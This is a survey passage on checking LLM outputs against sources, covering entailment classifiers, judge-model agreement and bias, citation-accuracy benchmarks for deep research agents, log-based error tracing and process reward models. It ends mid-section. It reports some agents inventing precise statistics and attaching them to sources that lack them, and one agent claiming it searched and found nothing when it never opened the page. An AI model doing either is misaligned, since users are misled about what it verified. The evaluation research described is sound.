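A FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, so checking each claim against five passages takes 130 to 205 model calls. MiniCheck is designed to be small enough to make that many calls practical.

Their classifier reads one document and one sentence and returns a number, normally between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 means "supported". If there are several documents, the highest number is used. The classifier gives no explanation.

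Most of the ingenuity is in the training data, which has to teach the model to combine facts from different places. The designers produced part of it like this:

1. A language model splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the lighthouse's closing date, they might be "The lighthouse closed the year the harbour silted up" and "The harbour silted up in 1956".
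3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document and the claim form a "supported" example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence missing. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this forms an "unsupported" example.

The two documents look almost alike, so a model that relies on shared words can't tell them apart. A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the designers added 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset. The best model trained on this data had 770 million parameters and matched the 2024 version of GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

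*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes a public hallucination leaderboard on which Vectara, a search company, has ranked language models since 2023 using its own classifier, HHEM. HHEM returns a score between 0 and 1. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues used it to compare each claim in a report with every retrieved document, kept the highest score for each claim, and averaged those scores.

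The top submission in a 2026 contest to reproduce a human ranking of report-writing systems used an off-the-shelf entailment classifier. It compared each cited passage with the first document the passage cited, and a system's score was the share of passages the classifier found supported. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the human one (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), while the organisers' own tool reached 0.64. This is weaker evidence about single verdicts, because a classifier can misjudge many claims and still rank systems well if its mistakes affect all the systems about equally.

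### How a judge model decides

For a support check, the developer gives the judge model the claim, the source and a rubric defining each verdict, and the model replies with a label. Thakur and colleagues included a version of Rashkin and colleagues' "According to the source" test in their prompt. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also give a reason and copy out the exact words at fault, so that a person could review the verdict.

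The verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt. When Valjakka and colleagues tried several prompts, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the gold labels 130 times under one and 33 times under another. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved eleven of the twelve language models tested.

### Classifiers and judge models on the same test

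The usual shared test is LLM-AggreFact, which MiniCheck's designers assembled from existing human-labelled datasets. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the test checks only whether the supplied text supports a statement. The next table gives macro-F1 scores on three of its datasets: REVEAL (model-written answers), MeetingBank (summaries of council meetings) and MediaSum (summaries of broadcast interviews). The scores date from January 2026 and appear on Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*, *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL* and *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum*. They probably come from experiments by Bai and colleagues.

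| Checker | Type | REVEAL | MeetingBank | MediaSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Judge model | 93.7 | 87.6 | 80.2 |
| o3 | Judge model | 92.2 | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge model | 88.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| AlignScore-large | Classifier | 92.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| MiniCheck | Classifier | 91.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

On REVEAL, the two classifiers perform about as well as the judge models, and both beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the summaries, they score 4 to 11 points below all three judge models. The comparison includes no model released in 2026, so the current gap may well be wider.

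Seo and colleagues found a similar split in 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. It scored 81.2 on their cleaned collection of 14 benchmarks, against 88.7 for OpenAI's o1 with worked examples. It trailed o1 by 3 points on scientific claims and by 16 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. MiniCheck seems to be weaker on claims that need several steps of reasoning. Part of this weakness comes from training, since adding 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples raised a similar small model from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

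### Labels that people dispute

All these scores depend on the gold labels being right. Seo and colleagues checked 1,749 items by looking for cases where at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label and gave a complete and coherent explanation. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 344 items this turned up. The original label was wrong in 117 cases, the item was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in the remaining 68.

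Some of the ambiguity arises when a claim depends on outside knowledge. For example, one summary refers to "United" where the article says "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United. A checker will accept this only if it uses knowledge of football that isn't in the article. In other cases, the document gives only part of a name, a phrase has two readings, or a claim rounds 1000.3 to 1000. Even the two reviewers initially agreed on only 52% of the items.

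Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine checkers, while o1 rose from third to second. The procedure probably favours language models somewhat, because Seo and colleagues looked for errors only where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label. A wrong label that all four agreed with would have stayed in. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their 16% rate of bad items to the original benchmarks, since they had already filtered out many unclear claims and sampled the rest to balance the labels.

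In the TREC comparison, trained human assessors and GPT-4o graded the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. They chose the same grade 56% of the time. Given how often each used the three grades, they would agree about 34% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.33. The assessors answered "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 18%.

On a second set of 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o. The two sets also covered different topics.

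The assessors may not have been better judges than GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to regrade 537 pairs, and in one comparison this person's grades had low agreement with both GPT-4o's (kappa of 0.27) and the original assessor's (0.07). In one printed example, an answer says that Taylor Swift's relationships with peers such as Joe Jonas were less fraught. The assessor gave full support, but GPT-4o's grade of "partial" looks right because the quoted passage never mentions Jonas. People and GPT-4o agreed much more closely on average scores than on single grades, and they ranked the 45 competing systems similarly, with a Kendall correlation above 0.79.

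### Eight judges and one doctored report

Leung, Lumer and colleagues published a more recent test, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, in July 2026. They generated a long report on 25 topics, including Amtrak and Antarctic penguins, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. The 19 kinds of alteration included wrong dates, invented details, reversed causes, exaggeration and links to real pages on the wrong subject. This produced 624 claim-source pairs.

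Each judge decided whether the source in every pair was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One altered claim calls the Taylor series "a finite sum of terms" and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines the series as an infinite sum and so does not support the claim.

To produce the gold labels, six language models answered the same 1,248 questions. All six agreed on 870, and a human reviewer confirmed those answers and decided the other 378. By these labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claim. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, so many of those must also have been labeled unsupported.

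| Judge model | Kappa, support | Kappa, relevance | Cost per verdict (cheapest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.65 | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.65 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 0.46 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 0.54 | 5.5 |

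Price is a poor predictor of a judge's scores here. On support, the confidence intervals for all eight judges' F1 scores overlap, so their ranking could be partly due to chance. The relevance scores differ more, but this may be because of the instructions. Judges had to decide whether the source provides "supporting information", which mixes relevance with support, and they often disagreed about sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

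The judges rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest alterations, such as understating a number or mixing true and false elements. They were much less reliable on sound claims. The false rejection rate for supported claims ran from 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. Those two judges have almost the same kappa, yet the published figures imply very different mistakes:

| Judge model | Supported claims rejected (of 115) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) |
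|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 (18%) | about 71 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 (47%) | about 12 (2%) |

In an ordinary report, where perhaps 80 of every 100 claims are supported, GPT-5.4-mini would misjudge about 17 of the 100 at the same rates, and GPT-OSS-120B about 38. Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges fail mainly by being too strict. That is fair for most of them, but GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted more claims than were supported according to the gold labels, so they must have wrongly accepted more claims than they wrongly rejected.

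The study has clear limits. It uses a single, deliberately adversarial document, and its false rejection rates are based on only 115 supported claims. The researchers work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, and nobody has yet repeated the test on other reports. The top-scoring models, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, were also among the six that helped make the labels. On the disputed cases that the human reviewer settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost its lead on support, with its F1 falling from 0.75 to 0.67 while GPT-5.4-mini's rose to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore have come first on support partly because it helped make the labels.

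### When the judge already has an opinion

A judge model should base its support verdict on the supplied text, even if its own answer would differ. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (January 2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with thirteen judge models and four sets of questions. They replaced reference answers with different ones, for example changing the answer to a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II. The judge then had to mark two candidate answers against the new reference. It should pass the one that names John and fail the one that names Buffon.

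The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the replacement drawn at random from other answers of the same type.

| Judge model | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A program that rejected everything would score 50%. The typical mistake was to reject an answer that matched the swapped reference.

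The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose cases where the judge disagreed with the original reference and swapped in the judge's own answer, so the swap itself was not the problem. Losses were also smaller for facts that change quickly, on which a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66 points, though this helped when the swapped answer was plausible.

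Lee and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation that persists in larger models. Their results look better for newer models, though, as GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets. The experiment also used short reference answers, many of them absurd, and they don't claim that the findings carry over to source documents. The findings are still a good reason to test a citation judge on sources that contradict common knowledge. A judge that has learned that the lighthouse served for 65 years might fail an answer that accurately reports the guidebook's figure of 75.

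### Larger models, repeated votes and divided roles

If one verdict is unreliable, a developer can use a larger judge, ask the same judge several times, or divide the work among several roles. In November 2026, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues compared these options. The study gave every method the same packet for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, so none had to search for evidence. Each packet mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

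Their divided procedure, the Tribunal, starts with an advocate and a challenger, who each propose quotations for or against the claim. Code confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each one without knowing which side it was meant to help. Code derives a verdict from the quotations that the auditor and the proposer interpret the same way. If no quotations remain, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

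| Method | Correct (of 300) | Claims decided | Correct when decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one call | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one call | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B, one call | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The larger judges did worse because they answered "not enough information" more often. For example, one claim names two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, and noted the missing names. The 27B model answered "not enough information", which is arguably what its instructions required. The result therefore partly reflects how strict the annotators were. The researchers had also developed the prompt with the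 9B model, compressed all the models and switched off their reasoning, so the result doesn't show that small judges are generally better.

Taking five votes added ten correct verdicts. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one, and the single judge's elsewhere, added nine at a similar cost. Neither gain is large, given that shuffling the passages and taking a vote changes whether 8% of the verdicts are right. Within the Tribunal, the outcome depended mostly on which model served as auditor. Using an auditor from a different developer didn't make the errors more independent. The mistakes of the 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were more alike than those of the two Qwen judges. All the methods handled disagreement between sources badly. The 9B judge recognised 7 of the 45 conflicting cases, and the Tribunals recognised none.

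Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The 9B judge still gave a decided verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, the 27B judge on 21 and the 9B Tribunal on 38. Most of these verdicts matched the gold label, so some of the leftover passages may have been relevant, or the models may have answered from memory. Other verdicts can't be explained either way. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and a leftover passage mentioned a prank website called React 365 in connection with a different story. Both of the Tribunal's proposing roles quoted the passage accurately, but as evidence against the claim. The auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted".

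## Scoring the citations in a research report

A deep research agent may cite dozens of web pages in a single report, and the report's citation score depends on how the checker splits, matches and judges the claims. Published support rates for different systems range from 24% to 94%, and differences between the checkers probably explain a good part of that range.

### Three tests for each citation

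Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models on 130 research questions. Each model worked as an agent with web search and wrote a report with citations. A conventional program then split the report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. Every pair went through three tests:

- **Link:** does the page load? Paywalls, blocked visitors and timeouts all count as failures.
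- **Relevance:** does a judge model think the page covers the same topic as the sentence?
- **Support:** does the page back the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence? The pair fails if the judge finds that the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is unsure.

The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Questions answered with a cited report | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
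|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
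| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

The commercial models' citations nearly always link to a working page on the right topic. For most of these models, the page supports the sentence citing it only about half the time, according to the judge's verdicts.

In a second experiment, the researchers limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (single searches or page requests). GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more gradually, from 80% to 58%. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which page stated which fact.

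### How much of this could be the checker's fault

The published figures suggest that the samples were smaller than they first appear. All the percentages in the table's first column are multiples of one thirtieth, which 130 questions can't produce, so each model may have answered only 30. In the tool-call experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's three scores with 10 calls are consistent with a total of 39 citations, and GPT-5.4's 79% with 2 calls could be 11 out of as few as 14. Even with samples that small, GPT-5.4's drop to 17% would be too large to put down to chance. Claude Opus 4.6's decline is less certain, though fairly steady.

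The judge is a bigger worry. Onweller and colleagues don't name it, and although they calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it. A review of that size is too small to give a precise error rate. If 25 of the reviewed claims were truly supported and the judge rejected 5 of them, its false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%. The eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested two months later wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of supported claims.

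If the judge here had the same error rates as GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected the fewest supported claims of those eight, GPT-5.4's true support rate would be about 50%, close to the reported 48%. If it had the error rates of GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected the most, the true rate would be about 90%.

The 90% is too high, however, because the same judge passed 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations. Even if all of Opus 4.5's citations were sound, the judge wrongly rejected only 23% of them. At that rate, GPT-5.4's true support could be at most 62% (0.477 ÷ 0.768), and GPT-5 Mini's at most 51%. A strict judge could therefore explain the best model's whole shortfall but only a minor part of most others'. Likewise, a constant error rate can't explain the drop from 79% to 17% in the tool-call experiment.

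This reasoning assumes that the judge is equally strict with every report, but the way the program pairs sentences with citations makes that doubtful. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to all the earlier uncited sentences. If the writer of a four-sentence paragraph meant the citation only for the last sentence, three of the four pairs will probably fail.

The program also tests each citation separately, so if two sources support a sentence only when taken together, both fail, as they would with MiniCheck. An agent that has read more pages may well write more sentences that combine sources, so this rule could cause some of the decline seen with more tool calls, even if the agent makes no more real errors.

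The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The topic of most pages is clear by then, and the limit can't directly lower the support score. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a similar limit for the support test. If there was one, the test would have counted any fact further down the page as missing.

The commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main test. If those counts are per report, GPT-5.4's 48% is hard to reconcile with the second experiment, where it scored lower at every setting of 10 or more calls.

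The ranking of the best and worst models and GPT-5.4's steep decline are probably real, but the absolute percentages are unreliable. It is also unclear how many of the failed claims were false, since some pages may not have mentioned them.

### Why published scores differ so widely

The most widely used citation score for these agents is FACT, from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). A judge model extracts statements from the report, pairs each with the web address cited for it, and merges pairs that repeat the same fact from the same address. It then reads each cited page and labels the pair "support" or "not support". Citation accuracy is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over 100 tasks.

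In spring 2025, four deep research agents scored between 78% and 90%. Among language models with a search tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94% and one of Perplexity's models scored 39%. In a sample of 100 pairs, the judge's verdicts matched people's on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. If those rates hold, the judge's errors would change a score of 78% by less than two points.

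*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, measures something else under a similar name. Each of its 100 tasks has about 39 criteria written by experts. On average, about 5 of these concern citations, mostly whether the report cites the right primary sources. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights, and negative scores are set to zero.

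Suppose a report on the lighthouse is scored on three citation criteria: citing the shipping register (+10), citing the newspaper (+5), and relying on an anonymous blog (−10). A report that cites the register and relies on the blog scores (10 − 10) ÷ 15, or 0%. *DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate, which here would be 1 in 3. On citation quality, the seven systems in its test scored 42% to 65% by the weighted measure and 55% to 76% by the pass rate.

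| | Onweller and colleagues | FACT | *DRACO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Sentence and citation | Statement and web address, duplicates merged | Expert-written criterion |
| Uncited claims | Share the citation at the end of their passage | Ignored, but a report with no citations scores 0 | Matter only if a criterion asks for a source |
| Dead links | Fail the link test | Not specified in the formulas | No step for opening pages in the main text |
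| Range of scores | 24–77% | 39–94% | 42–65% |

Dead links can shift a score by several points. Suppose a report has 100 citations. Ten don't load, and 72 of the other 90 support their claims. The report's accuracy is 72% if the dead links count as unsupported and 80% if the checker leaves them out. FACT's formulas allow only "support" and "not support", so they don't specify how to count dead links. Rao and colleagues found that some dead links came from invented references, and they point out that existing deep research benchmarks don't check whether a cited address exists.

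Uncited claims can matter even more. Suppose a report makes 40 claims that need a source and cites one for 10 of them, and 9 of those citations hold up. FACT gives it 90%. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the share of claims with a citation (25%) and the share of cited claims that the source supports (90%) into an F1 score of 39%. On this measure, three open-source agents scored 1%, 5% and 16%. The first two rarely cited anything, but the one that scored 5% did best of the three on a separate test of whether its claims were true.

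Perplexity's, Google's and OpenAI's deep research agents rank in that order on both FACT (90%, 81% and 78%) and *DRACO*'s citation criteria (65%, 52% and 46%), though the two tests used different versions of at least some of them. With only three systems, the match could easily be chance.

The two measures can rank the same model very differently. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate of the 14 models that Onweller and colleagues tested, but the lowest citation quality of the seven systems in *DRACO*. It may cite pages that support its sentences but are not the primary sources the experts wanted. This is only a guess, because the tasks and prompts also differed.

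The choice of judge can change scores substantially, even with the same reports and criteria. The top system's overall *DRACO* score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, but the top four systems stayed in the same order with all three judges. A citation percentage therefore means little without the checker's name and settings, although a ranking by a single checker may be more useful.

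### False claims with matching citations

Even a perfect citation checker passes a false claim if the source contains the same error, as with the lighthouse guidebook. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a plausible false version of it, both with citations that supported them. The FACT score stayed the same as they replaced a growing share of the true claims with the false ones, from none to all.

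That result follows from the design, so the small number of pairs hardly matters. FACT checks only whether a page supports a claim, and every false claim had a page that supported it. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents cite false sources in practice.

Their remedy is a checker that does its own research, one of the agent-based evaluators that You and colleagues survey. It works in four steps:

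1. A language model picks the 30 most important factual claims in the report.
2. For each claim, it writes neutral search queries. To check that inflation fell to 2%, it searches for "current inflation rate", because a search for the 2% figure would tend to return pages that agree with it.
3. It collects passages that support the claim and, separately, passages that oppose it.
4. A judge model labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

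The factuality score is (supported + ½ × partially supported) ÷ (supported + partially supported + contradicted). In the experiment, the score fell steadily as false claims replaced true ones. But fifteen pairs are too few to estimate how often the new checker would reject true claims or accept false ones.

The formula also leaves out unverifiable claims. If the checker confirms 6 of the 30 claims and finds nothing on the other 24, the report scores 100%. The method depends on web search, which often fails to find the evidence that settles a claim and may return more pages with the same mistake.

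Outdated sources cause a similar problem. Ben Avraham and colleagues had an agent write reports on 20 fast-changing subjects, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, once with current sources and once with only sources published by the end of January 2025. DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score, which a judge model assigns without searching, was 50.0 for both sets. DREAM, which searches for current facts and turns them into a checklist, gave the reports an average of 79 with current sources and 45 with the older ones.

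### Checking what the agent read

A finished report doesn't show what its agent looked at, but a log of the agent's tool calls does. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a checker that scores these logs with fixed rules and no judge model, and tests it on the simulated records of a company, including its chats, tickets and internal web pages. One question was whether anyone had created a certain kind of page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March 2026. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that nobody had. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it.

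Flynt gave the question and the agent's written answer to two judge models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90, praising the agent for checking all the activity on that date, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. The fixed rules gave the answer 0 and the search 0.27, for a combined score of 0.19.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the judges, because they saw neither the correct answer nor the log. It is also a single example, and checking against a simple answer key would have caught the mistake. But it shows how convincing an unsupported "I looked and found nothing" can be. Claims like this are common in research reports, and there is usually no page to cite for them.

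The log matters more when the answer happens to be right. Flynt gives the example of an agent that has to work out whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. The agent answers "yes" because of a report dated 12 March. The customer may really have been at risk, but the agent used evidence the employee couldn't have seen.

To catch such cases, somebody has to specify in advance which records the agent should search and which are off limits. This is practical for a company's own files but much harder for the open web. On the 39 questions in Flynt's test set about whether something had happened, the agent averaged 0.36 for its answers when it could search and 0.49 when it couldn't, so searching may have made it too confident that things were absent.

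Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, use logs to find where citation mistakes begin. In many deep research systems, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can get lost whenever one agent passes its work to the next.

Their method takes a sentence that an agent wrote and compares it with what that agent had received:

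1. A judge model looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The method removes any passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the agent dropped it. If it has some but not enough to cover the supporting passages, its citations are insufficient.

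The method traces a mistake in the final report by starting with the orchestrator and working backwards until it finds an agent that made an error. It uses the pages saved in the log, so dead or altered links don't affect the result. The researchers applied it to three open-source systems on 20 tasks.

| System | Sentences needing a citation that had adequate support | Mistakes traced to the orchestrator | Mistakes that were hallucinations |
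|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 59% | 85% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 29% | 53% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the mistakes in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations for facts the agent did have. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. A citation score alone would not distinguish poorly recorded sources from invented statistics, although the first problem calls for better bookkeeping and the second probably calls for a better model.

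The orchestrator's share of the errors is probably too high, because the tracing stops at the first error found. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator's error is counted. In AI-Q, 71% of the researcher agent's sampled sentences contained a mistake, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's, though Hirsch and colleagues point out that many of an agent's sentences never reach the report.

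The judge was GPT-5 mini. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. The kappa was 0.62, not far below the 0.71 between the annotators. This check did not cover the other two systems.

The agents that handled one page at a time had error rates of 1% to 15% in their summaries and extracts, while AI-Q's summaries of several pages at once had mistakes in 62% of sentences. This gives some support to the idea that accuracy falls with more tool calls because of information overload, though the agents also ran on different models.

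Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. The share of adequately supported sentences rose from about 65% to 70% with each change, but the standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The share of appropriate citations rose more clearly with the page extracts, from 88% to 94%.

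## Grading a reasoning trace step by step

A citation checker can test only what an answer takes from a source. When a model calculates or deduces something itself, a checker has to examine the reasoning instead. Process reward models do this by scoring each step of a trace. Developers use the scores to locate mistakes, choose among several solutions and give models rewards during training. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where final answers are easy to check against an answer key.

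### Cutting the trace and scoring the steps

Most systems split a trace into steps at its blank lines, which can break one solution into a dozen fragments and leave another with several deductions in a single step. To make the steps more even, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed the line breaks from its test solutions and had a language model insert new ones between complete steps of the argument. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

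A process reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, removed the part that predicts the next word, replaced it with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model to give the right number at the end of each step. To score step i, such a model reads the question and everything up to that step:

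score of step i = f(question, step 1, …, step i)

In the lighthouse trace that subtracts 1881 from 1956 and gets 65, a good model would give high scores to the steps that report the two dates and a score close to 0 to the subtraction. It could not detect that the guidebook had misprinted the opening year.

### Turning step scores into one number

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is right, provided that each score is a probability and the errors are independent. Taking the minimum treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. Some developers use only the score of the last step. These rules can disagree, as in this invented example of two five-step solutions to the same problem:

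| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The product and the last step rank A higher, while the minimum ranks B higher. The better method depends on what the scores mean. If a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being right, five such steps are riskier than four strong steps and one with about a 50% chance, so the product correctly ranks A higher. If the model often gives sound steps a score of 0.80, the minimum is the better guide, because only A contains a step with a score low enough to suggest an error.

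The product also depends on how finely the trace is split into steps. If someone splits each of A's steps in two and both halves keep the original score, A's product drops from 0.41 to 0.17, below B's. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, avoids this problem. It stays at 0.84 for A and 0.80 for B however finely the steps are split.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much the choice between the product and the geometric mean matters by applying both to the same step scores from a Qwen process reward model. The two rules chose different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems, each with 32 candidates. But they chose a solution with the right answer almost equally often, on 372 problems with the product and 369 with the geometric mean.

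Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, added the shortened copy to the candidates and had the model score it again. Across seven scoring models and two sets of problems, the chosen solution changed more often under the product rule than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, so a solution can rank higher because part of its argument is missing. For the Qwen model, the difference was only a point or two and could be due to chance.

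### Three ways to label a step

A process reward model learns from steps that people or programs have already marked right or wrong. People marked the first large set, PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems. Few other teams could afford human marking on this scale, and many looked for automatic methods.

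Math-Shepherd popularized the most common substitute, which needs only an answer key. A model takes a solution up to the end of a given step and finishes it several times, usually eight. A program then counts how many continuations reach the right answer. The step's label can be "soft", meaning the share of continuations that succeed, or "hard", meaning "correct" if any continuation succeeds and "wrong" if they all fail.

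Suppose a step is wrong but 3 of its 8 continuations still reach the right answer. Those continuations might correct the mistake, or contain another mistake that cancels it, as in the lighthouse trace. The step's soft label is 0.375, but its hard label is "correct", the same as for a flawless step from which all eight continuations succeed.

The any-success rule can easily accept a wrong step. If continuations from that step recover three times in eight on average, the rule accepts it 98% of the time with eight continuations (1 − (5/8)⁸). Even if they recover only one time in ten, it accepts the step 57% of the time. On hard problems, the rule can make the opposite mistake. If the model can finish a sound start only one time in twenty, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the rule labels the step as wrong.

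Requiring more successes would catch more wrong steps but also reject more sound ones. Zhang and colleagues tried every minimum from one success in eight to seven in eight, and results got steadily worse as the threshold rose. A developer who has only sampled labels is therefore better off keeping the any-success rule, despite its flaw. The underlying problem is that sampling measures the chance of reaching a correct answer from a given point, not whether the latest step is right.

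The third source of labels is a judge model, a large language model that reads the solution and marks each step directly. These labels don't depend on chance in the continuations, but they miss any errors the judge can't detect.

### Finding the earliest error

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test whether a checker can find mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level. For each solution, the checker must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Later steps don't count because it is unclear whether a step that builds on an error is correct. If step 2 wrongly concludes that x = 2, step 3 may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

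The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three of them marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly for lack of agreement, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

ProcessBench has its own version of F1:

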